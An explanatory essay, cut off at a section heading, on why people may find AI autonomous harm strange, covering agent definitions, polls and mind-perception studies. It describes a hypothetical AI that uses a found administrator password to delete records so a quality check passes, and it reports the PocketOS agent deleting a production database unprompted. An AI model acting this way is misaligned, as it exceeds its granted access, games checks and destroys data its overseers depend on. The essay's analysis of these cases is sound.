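# Why the public finds it strange that a technology could act as an agent and a threat

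## Tools, agents and three ways a technology can do harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Public arguments about it mostly resemble those about earlier technologies. Supporters expect new medicines, cheaper goods and faster science, while critics expect lost jobs, fraud, surveillance and new weapons. A less familiar worry is that an AI system might itself pursue some goal and do serious harm in the process, though no person meant it to. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who review this debate, describe how it moved from expert circles and science fiction novels to the front of public discussion. They write that the people who take the danger most seriously discuss AI as a potentially autonomous agent that could seize control of critical infrastructure, or of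 humanity as a whole.

Many people who accept every other item on the list balk at that one. It is easy to picture a drug that cures a disease, a bridge that falls down, or a poison that a terrorist releases in a station. A technology that acts against people is harder to picture, even for some people who know computers well. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow stated the difficulty clearly in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The post is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Fortnow grants that a crafty, sentient machine bent on destruction could succeed, and he worries that people will misuse AI or trust it when they shouldn't. But he does not accept that a machine would have hostile goals of its own. He writes that treating a computation as an agent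 "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

Other writers start from the opposite observation. *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, assumed that people fear AI will acquire a will of its own and overthrow its masters, beyond any fear of accidents or misuse. It asked why AI provokes this fear when steam, electricity and atomic energy raised more ordinary challenges. We therefore cannot assume that the public finds the idea strange, and checking whether it does requires terms that keep the same meaning throughout.

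### Tools and agents

A tool is something whose effects people attribute to its user, who chooses both the goal and the steps. A hammer lands where the carpenter swings it, and people don't blame the hammer if it hits a thumb. An agent selects actions in pursuit of a goal, which someone else may have set. A courier who follows a dispatcher's orders still chooses the route, and a program can also choose how to pursue a goal it was given.

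In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues made this testable. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a delivery robot might turn left because the left corridor leads to the kitchen. If the corridors are swapped and the robot turns right after it has had a chance to find out, then it was turning left to reach the kitchen. A wind-up toy pointed left would keep rolling left after the swap. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same work and adds that the system must be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes, since otherwise it could not choose an action for its outcome.

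*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions of an agent going back to 1995, when Castelfranchi described one as a system whose behaviour is oriented toward a certain state of the world. It also includes a much looser definition from the software company Salesforce, which applies the word to AI that can understand and answer customer inquiries without human intervention. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) objects to this loosening and sets three minimum conditions. An agent must change its environment in lasting, measurable ways, pursue objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and keep an updated picture of its surroundings that influences what it does. A language model that answers each message with no memory of earlier ones does not meet these conditions. The same model may well meet them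 if it is given a memory, a list of tasks and permission to run commands on a company's servers. Whether an AI system is an agent therefore depends partly on what people connect to it.

These conditions do not include consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, lists planning, deception and the evasion of oversight among the capabilities that could let an AI system escape human control. It defines all of them by observable outputs and their effects, without assuming that the systems feel or experience anything. Philosophers do connect agency with consciousness. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) cites a survey in which most theories of consciousness referred to agency, which suggests that a conscious being must be an agent, but it does not follow that an agent must be conscious.

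The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It chose its moves by searching ahead for positions that favoured it. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it won without any love of chess or desire to prove itself. The best way to predict its next move was to ask which move would help it win.

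An agent can also do harm without malice, because in pursuing a goal it can damage things it has no attitude toward. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the story in which overworked AIs turn on humanity out of resentment, because it assumes without argument that a machine would have human emotions. They expect AI to be indifferent to people, who would die as a side effect of its pursuing something else or as a means to it. One can doubt their forecast, as many experts do, and still accept the point about motive.

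*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving "agent" for beings that act with forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on themselves. By that definition, present machines are tools, and the historian Yuval Harari was mistaken to tell television audiences that AI is an agent and not a tool. The disagreement is partly verbal, because someone could accept that a program plans several steps ahead and deletes a file, yet still refuse to call it an agent. It is also about responsibility, since Margaryan fears that talk of machine agency shifts attention away from the people who design and control the machines. That is a good reason to be careful about whom to blame, but it has little bearing on what a system will do next. For that question, the behavioural definition is the useful one. A program can also be both an agent and a tool, since "agent" describes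 how it behaves and "tool" describes where people assign the credit. Its owner can still be responsible for the result when the program plans its own steps.

How people perceive a system is also separate from how it behaves, and psychologists usually measure that perception on two dimensions. Perceived agency is how much people think something can plan, decide and act, and perceived experience is how much they think it can sense and feel.

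### One loss, told three ways

Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics loses thousands of its patient records overnight.

In one version, the clinics run a program every night to clear out entries from before 2015. A programmer typed a "less than" sign the wrong way round, so the program clears out everything since 2015 instead. This is an accident, which means that a fault or mistake caused the harm, and neither a person nor a machine chose the harmful step as a means to anything.

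In another, a manager has been billing for operations that never took place. The auditors arrive tomorrow, so he orders the clinics' AI system to delete the records, and it does. This is misuse, which is harm people do by using a technology for bad ends.

Now suppose the manager is honest and the code is sound. The owner asks the AI system to get the database through its quality check by morning. The check keeps failing because thousands of old records lack a microchip number, and the only way to get the numbers is to phone the pets' owners. The system works out that the database would pass without those records. Its account doesn't have permission to delete anything, but it finds an administrator's password in a settings file, uses it to delete the records, and reports that the database now passes. This is called autonomous harm, which is harm that follows from what an AI system does to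 achieve a goal, without anyone having intended it.

The records are lost in every version, but a lock on the delete command would have saved them from the faulty program. The AI system in the last version met such a lock and planned around it. The test from *Discovering Agents* also distinguishes the two. If the quality check had counted a missing record as a failure, the AI system would have had no reason to delete anything and would have tried something else. The faulty program would still have deleted the records because its sign was reversed.

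The last version doesn't require the software to break. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for cases like it, in which the goal someone gives a system only imperfectly captures what they want. The owner wanted good records but asked for a passing check. Systems can also learn the wrong goal in training. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

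Not all experts divide the harms this way. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reports that experts usually divided the risks into just two groups, misuse and accidents, with "accident" covering any harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The reversed sign and the borrowed password would both count as accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside fabricated facts and flawed code, though it defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A reader who meets the subject through such headings could understandably picture an ordinary product fault, such as a washing machine flooding a kitchen.

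Later schemes separate these cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible, and distinguishes humans who use AI as a tool from AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify harm by what the system knew. They call it a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew that the developer did not intend the result. They treat a misaligned AI as an adversary, but this need not involve malice, because they use "know" very broadly, to include a bias learned in training and even a sincere belief that the harmful act is good. The distinction matters to them because, where there is no adversary, they expect ordinary safety engineering such as testing to work about as well on AI mistakes as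 on human ones.

In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout. That agent was also pursuing a goal, so the case is on the border between accident and autonomous harm, however it is described.

People can still be to blame for harm that happens "without anyone having intended it". Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticise looking only at the most immediate cause. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers who felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency braking. Likewise, the owner of the veterinary clinics set a careless target and employed someone who left a password lying about.

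Something close to the last version of the story has happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* relates founder Jer Crane's account that a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds on April 24, 2026. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied, in text quoted by Information Age, that nobody had asked for a deletion and that it had acted on its own to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials. An explanation that a model writes after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but it is clear enough without one that the agent had a task, met an obstacle and took a destructive step that nobody had ordered.

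Baba Aissa (2026), in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("it's entirely this guy's fault"), describes the public quarrel that followed. Crane held Cursor and Claude responsible, but people online disagreed, and the title gives their view. Crane described the software as something that had acted, while his critics saw it as a power tool that he had used carelessly. Headlines sometimes combine both views. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, "rogue" suggests that the machine went its own way, but "accidentally" withdraws the suggestion.

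"An AI agent destroyed a company's data" and "a company lost its data after giving software too much access" could both be true of the same nine-second incident. If the choice of description changes what people conclude, that is a framing effect, which is a change in judgement caused by how something is described when the facts are the same or nearly the same.

### Three claims to test

The idea that the public finds an active technological threat strange, and that this matters, contains three claims:

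1. People seldom see a technology as an agent.
2. People accept a technology's benefits more easily than they accept an active threat from it.
3. This lowers support for safety measures, meaning rules or practices that aim to prevent serious harm from AI, such as required testing, independent standards, slower development or bans.

The first two claims are about psychology and the third is about politics. Any one of them could be false even if the other two are true. They are easy to treat as one because they make a neat story in that order: people see a tool, so they expect benefits, so they see no need for rules.

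People might see agents everywhere and find them charming. Someone who thinks a chatbot plans, decides and acts may regard it as a helpful colleague, and may find the idea that it could do harm in pursuit of a goal as odd as Fortnow does. It also matters which technology people have in mind. A person can be sure that today's software is a tool and that some future system will not be, so answers to a survey question about "AI" may be about two different things.

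Everyone could still see AI as a tool even if the supposed preference for good news did not exist. A person may expect AI to do far more harm than good, and find a robot uprising easier to believe in than a cure for cancer, without thinking that any program in use today selects its own actions. A test of the preference has to compare belief in AI's benefits with belief in an active threat from AI. Pessimism about jobs or fraud would not refute it, since neither requires a machine that acts against anyone. A survey question about whether people are "concerned about AI" does not make this comparison.

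Even if both psychological claims hold, the political one may not. People want brakes inspected and drivers licensed without thinking of cars as agents, and fear of misuse alone could justify strict rules for AI. People who do see AI as an active threat might still not support regulation, because they think the threat is hopeless, too remote to spend money on, or one that only their own country's AI companies can be trusted to meet. The political claim is also about cause, so a poll in which worried people favour regulation cannot settle it. Both answers might come from a general distrust of technology companies. Better evidence would come from changing how people see AI, with as little else changed as possible, and then asking what rules they want.

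## What polls say about AI acting on its own

Pollsters usually ask about AI in general, but a few have separated misuse from autonomous harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) asked American adults whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Misuse by people was the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents were for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

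Only 33% of adults in the poll named autonomous agents as a bigger worry than people misusing AI. This fits the idea that the public finds an active technological threat odd, since people are much more familiar with criminals than with machines that have plans. But a third of adults is a large share for an idea that supposedly makes no sense to the public. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat), so at least 40% were concerned about survival without naming agents as the bigger worry. Some of them may expect a person to do the damage, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, while others may fear both misuse and agents but had to choose one. The survival question can't be used to separate these groups because it didn't specify how the threat would come about.

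Asking about each worry separately gives a different impression. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though this was not the most common worry in the poll. The wording is close to the definition of autonomous harm, since "on their own" rules out a person giving the order. But it doesn't quite require the AI to have a goal, so someone who pictures a self-driving car swerving into a bus queue could say yes.

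Other pollsters have not separated the misuse of AI from AI acting on its own. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon "be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave developing weapons of mass destruction and blackmailing users as examples. 63% said yes. Building a weapon with AI is misuse, but blackmail could be either a criminal's scheme or a step that the AI system takes by itself. Respondents gave a single answer covering all of these possibilities.

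Many people seem to accept that AI could cause harm on its own when a pollster describes the idea, but it seems less likely to come to mind when they answer in their own words. The polling firm Civiqs surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 for *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), and two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were wrong information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Some who mentioned control may have meant that AI could escape it, but the answer fits a complaint about a lack of regulation just as well. In Britain, the polling company YouGov used an AI interviewer for open-ended conversations, and 32% of the people interviewed raised misuse and online harms such as fraud, scams and deepfakes.

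### One question since 2023

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI give only a snapshot, but YouGov has repeated its question about extinction. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. That November, the total was 43% of 1,989 adults. The trade site MarketingProfs reported that the total was down to 36% of 1,110 adults in the wave of November 27 to December 3, 2024.

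So concern fell before it rose. In the 2024 wave, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, well above the national figure. People are poor judges of their own expertise, but the result is hard to reconcile with Fortnow's kind of scepticism, which holds that the danger seems real only to people who don't understand computers.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. These figures don't show what happened between the two dates. If concern among conservatives fell during the national dip of 2024, it has since recovered. The two groups gave almost the same answer in 2023 but were 17 points apart three years later. Even so, many conservatives were still concerned about something that is supposed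 to sound absurd.

People seem to worry more when a poll names AI. By March 2026 YouGov had also asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. Anyone who worries that AI will end the human race should logically worry that a technology will, since AI is one. Yet the 41% is lower than the 46% who worried about AI in 2023, and the 46% of Democrats is well below the 61% of liberals who worried about AI that September. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but "a technology" also gives people nothing to picture, whereas they now know a story about how AI could go wrong.

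Other threats ranked above AI as possible causes of extinction. In the April 2023 research, at least four of them concerned more Americans. When YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three likely causes in August 2025, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Nuclear weapons are a clear example of a technology used as a tool, because a person has to launch them.

British polls also show considerable unease, but they are less specific about what people fear. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI, while 24% thought it positive for humanity. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry during a week of public warnings about the technology. But people can worry about AI's impact because of their jobs. On September 10, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending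 all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. This question comes closer to testing whether the idea seems strange, since people can find an outcome realistic without being concerned about it. For the same reason, its answers can't be compared directly with those in the American series.

All of these pollsters interviewed Americans or Britons, so the figures don't represent world opinion. People in countries with different films, politics and experience of machines may find the idea of AI acting on its own stranger or less strange.

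### September 2026

The September polls came amid a run of alarming news. In several incidents over the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents took actions nobody had authorised, and headline writers called them "rogue", a term that is still disputed. In the second week of September, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the call (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction and continued to treat AI development as a national priority.

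The polling firm Public First began interviewing people for the news outlet Politico on September 13. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results for 2,064 adults. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

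Measuring a change in opinion requires a question that pollsters asked both before and after mid-September, and two questions come close. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the March result. Several organisations asked whether AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers February, and YouGov (2026) covers May and early June. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, which ran from September 24 to 28.

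| Share who gave this answer | Before the September warnings | After them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55%, March (Bloomberg Law) | 53%, September (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| AI is moving too fast, all adults | 63%, February (Pew Research Center); 71%, May (YouGov) | 64%, September (Labow) |
| AI is moving too fast, Democrats | 71%, May 29 to June 1 (YouGov) | 76%, September (Labow) |
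| AI is moving too fast, Republicans | 66%, May 29 to June 1 (YouGov) | 54%, September (Labow) |

Overall opinion on these broad questions barely moved, while the gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 22. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the polls let people answer. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. In the AP-NORC survey, nearly everyone chose one of three speeds, and an undecided Republican who has to choose may well pick "about right". Still, if the public had just discovered a frightening new danger, overall opinion would presumably have moved more.

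Much of the souring had happened earlier. Quinnipiac's 55% in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Semafor reported that Bentley University and Gallup found nearly four in ten adults saying AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. It also found that attitudes shifted along party lines before anyone resigned from Anthropic. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

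The incidents showed machines doing things that nobody had asked for, which could explain the rise in fear of extinction, but the timing alone can't establish that. An American who answered a pollster in late September could have heard about the incidents, the resignation, the essay and the president's reply within a few weeks, perhaps in the same news report. If the incidents alone had caused the rise, liberals and conservatives would probably have reacted about equally. They didn't, which suggests that people took their cue from politicians or from the news outlets they trust. But the same pattern would appear if the incidents had alarmed everyone and Trump had then reassured his own voters, or if liberals had turned against the AI companies long before and were ready to agree with almost any alarming statement about their products.

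The Politico figures are some evidence against a purely partisan explanation. Despite Trump's reassurance, 60% of people who voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Landymore adds that the two groups were equally likely to call this outcome almost certain.

Interviewing the same people again would show who had changed their minds and what their politics had been beforehand. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned largely the same panel in February and March and again in June and July 2026, which gives a baseline from before September. Another round would not show which piece of news changed people's minds. To find that out, researchers would have to give some people an account of an incident, others a warning from an executive and others neither, and then ask all of them the same question.

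### What "concerned" can mean

In mid-2026, the share of Americans who regarded AI as a threat to humanity ranged from 17% to 73%, depending on the question. These figures can all be correct because they mostly measure different things. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 37% at least a significant one and 17% a near certainty. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

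How "concerned" people are about something depends on both how likely they think it is and how bad it would be. A father whose daughter is on a plane may be very concerned about a crash and still be quite sure there won't be one. For an outcome as bad as extinction, even a small probability can justify concern. Quinnipiac also asked about a very weak claim, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. To be unconcerned about that, people have to be fairly confident that nothing of the sort can happen. The 73% figure therefore shows that most Americans do not rule the idea out, which is good evidence that they don't find it unthinkable but poor evidence that they expect it to happen.

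Respondents may mean different things by a "moderate" risk of extinction, the middle option on the scale. One may mean a chance of one in a hundred and another a chance of one in two, and someone with no idea may choose it because it feels safe. A quarter of the Politico sample picked "moderate", and the claim that a majority sees a serious danger depends on them. Headline writers then presented the ratings as feelings. Landymore's headline describes a majority of Americans as "terrified", and Common Dreams ran *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), although the respondents had rated a risk. YouGov (2026) did ask about feelings, in a survey that began on March 31 and let people tick as many words as they liked. The answers were milder: 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

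A forced choice has the opposite weakness, because it shows which threat more people choose but not how much they fear either one. Quinnipiac could have found 52% to 33% whether the public was calm about both misuse and autonomous agents or panicking about both. If the share choosing autonomous agents rose to 45% next year, people might have become more afraid of agents or less worried about criminals.

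Wording also affects how partisan the subject looks. On Politico's question about the destruction of humanity, the two camps were 10 points apart. A few days later, on September 18 to 21, YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, and 53% of Democrats called them very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, a gap of 24 points (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). "AI risks" can include jobs, schools and data centres as well as extinction, so the larger gap may not reflect more disagreement about autonomous machines. Labow reports that when AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritise, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important.

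### Worry and priority

About eight in ten adults rated human control of AI as a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But respondents judged each goal separately and could call all of them important, so the answers don't show what people would give up to keep AI under control.

Jain's poll made voters choose their two top issues. Only 6% chose AI, although 27% thought it was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but didn't choose AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and did choose AI. Taken literally, these answers are bizarre, because someone who expects a technology to kill everyone ought to care about it more than about everyday concerns such as petrol prices.

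Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see an effect in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. It is also possible that some respondents call extinction "likely" to express a general dislike of AI rather than to make a forecast. Others may mean it but see nothing to vote for. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. Jain's interviews all took place before September, so they can't show whether the warnings made AI a higher priority for anyone.

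A person can easily imagine machines as a threat and still worry more about something else. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC survey, describes loss of control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. One respondent, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up "Terminator", the film in which, as he put it, the robots came back and killed everybody, and told reporters that people relate to it. But his number one concern was his job, and he could "just see" a line of self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and all night.

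## When people see a machine as having a mind

People who watch a driverless truck stop for a deer will probably say that it saw the deer and decided to stop. They may say so even if they know that software runs the truck and have never wondered whether software can decide anything. Psychologists have studied this habit since at least the 1940s.

People come to see a machine as having a mind in roughly three steps. They notice a cue, such as movement, speech or unexpected behaviour. They explain the cue by attributing a purpose to the machine. Then they judge what a machine with that purpose can do, and whether it can feel. For example, when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into a chair leg, backs off and comes round the other side, its owner concludes that it is trying to get past the chair. She may also decide that it knows the way to the kitchen, or that it is frustrated. People can stop at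 any of these steps, and not every step is a mistake. Believing that the vacuum cleaner is frustrated is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, motives or feelings to something that is not human. But a machine can pursue a goal, by the behavioural definition of an agent, so someone who sees a purpose in one may be right.

### Triangles, computers and cars that won't start

Movement alone can lead people to see a mind in an object, even one without a face or a voice. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one woman described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he"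 towards the end. All the others described living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds), and 19 told a connected story. In one story, a man beats up his rival, follows a girl into a room and smashes the walls in a rage when she and the rival escape.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers can't show that people see minds unprompted, but they do show how closely viewers agree on a character. Asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of the 36 used words such as aggressive, mean or bully. Heider and Simmel traced this to the way the large triangle moves. It hits more often than the small one, drives it backwards and keeps hitting it once it is motionless against the wall. When they ran the film in reverse for 44 more students, all but two still saw human actions, but the stories varied much more. The film's makers had planned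 a fight and a chase, and viewers might not have seen persons in shapes that drifted at random.

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues studied computers rather than shapes, in a line of research known as "computers are social actors". They argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, without believing that computers have minds. One such rule is that praise from others counts for more than self-praise. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), computer-literate people applied this rule to computers and treated different voices as distinct agents.

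The best-known experiment in the series, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give a kinder opinion of a lesson when the teacher asks for it than when a stranger does. A computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. The students then rated the session either on that computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The computer had called itself "this computer" and never "I", and the participants insisted that they had not been polite to it.

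Each group had only ten students, and a larger study did not reproduce the result. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and got an average of 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. A computer that behaved socially at all was strange in the early 1990s, and later studies mostly found the effect with technology that was new at the time. Alternatively, today's participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. The original difference could also have been due to chance, which is a risk with groups of ten. If novelty is the reason, people may treat today's chatbots socially for a while and then stop, as Heyselaar expects, though a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce gives far stronger social cues than a quiz program did.

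In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why people see human qualities in some things and not in others. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People know most about human beings, so they apply that knowledge to anything that brings it to mind. A human shape, voice or gesture will do this, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots. The second factor is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict whatever one has to deal with. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company, which should make a lonely person more inclined to see a mind in a pet or a program.

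In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley illustrates effectance with a car. The driver thinks nothing of it when it starts, but sees it as having a mind and gets angry at it when it won't. This suggests that the same AI system could look like a tool for months and then like an agent on the day it does something unexpected. That fits the PocketOS case, in which the founder asked his coding agent to explain itself after it deleted his database. The theory also suggests that safe, predictable software will give people little practice in thinking of AI as something with goals.

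### Planning without feeling

Once people see a mind in something, they still have to decide what kind of mind it is. Until 2007, researchers mostly assumed that people place things on a single scale from less mind to more. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested this assumption in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* with online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, a respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on one question, such as which of the two was better able to feel pain. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgements, and respondents completed 2,399 surveys.

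They then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The capacities formed two groups, experience and agency. Experience covered 11 of them, including hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness, and accounted for 88% of the variation between characters. Agency covered the other seven (self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought) and accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

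People use the two dimensions to answer different moral questions. If two characters had each caused a death, respondents thought the one with more agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). When they imagined being forced to harm one of the characters, they found it more painful to harm the one with more experience (0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency). People should therefore be willing to blame a machine that seems able to plan but not to feel, and should not mind switching it off.

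Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call the conclusion premature. In their view, the two dimensions may describe how people tell different beings apart rather than how they think about mental life itself. That limitation is tolerable here because the question is where people place AI among other beings.

Ratings of machines' minds have varied a good deal between studies. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, review the earlier ratings. In a 2007 survey, people rated the robot Kismet between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with a dead woman on experience. In a later study by Jacobs and colleagues, participants rated eight real products, including Siri, Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot Sophia, all below a frog on agency. People may have rated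 machines lower once they had some at home, but the two studies also used different machines and comparisons.

Ladak and colleagues then ran the broadest comparison so far. They recruited 975 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated 13 of 26 entities after seeing a name, a picture and a two-sentence description. Fourteen of the 26 entities were AIs. For agency, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. For experience, they rated how far it can feel pain and pleasure.

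An adult human scored 93.7 for agency and a rock scored 4.0. The 14 AIs ranged from 21.9 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.4 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. All of them scored above a hard drive and below an ant. The AIs scored lower for experience, from 4.9 for the Roomba to 16.9 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's experience score was not statistically different from a rock's.

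A rating "below an ant" may mean that people doubt an AI can restrain itself, rather than that they refuse to see it as an agent, because half of the measure is about self-control. Someone worried about autonomous harm would share that doubt. The self-control half is presumably also why Cicero's score was statistically no different from a human toddler's.

Participants gave higher ratings for responsibility, which covered how morally wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software scored 54.6, about the same as a chimpanzee, while Cicero scored well below it. So people did not simply hold the best planner most responsible, perhaps because a car can kill someone and it is hard to see how a Diplomacy program could hurt anyone.

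More recent ratings also put agency above experience. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited people at community fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave AI in general an average of 4.24 for agency, slightly above the midpoint, and 2.31 for experience. They then chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jackie, and rated it 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. Half of them had read beforehand that Jackie had a deep mind and the other half that there was no mind behind its warm manner, so the averages mix people with opposite expectations. Still, the conversation evidently did not persuade most of them that it had a mind. In a study that Ladak and colleagues cite, by contrast, people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after seeing its replies to just three prompts.

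*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring views about purpose directly. Participants gave acting with purpose and intent the lowest score of the abilities they rated, and split almost evenly between agreeing, disagreeing and neither. They based their judgements of social intelligence mainly on observable behaviour, such as responding to emotion or seeming pleasant. If nearly everybody found the idea of a machine with purposes absurd, or nearly everybody accepted it, we would expect a less even split.

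These judgements also shift easily. People see less mind in AI than in living things, but *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites research in which the difference depended on role and context. For example, people saw more mind in a robot after imagining someone treating it kindly.

### Blame when the AI chooses the method

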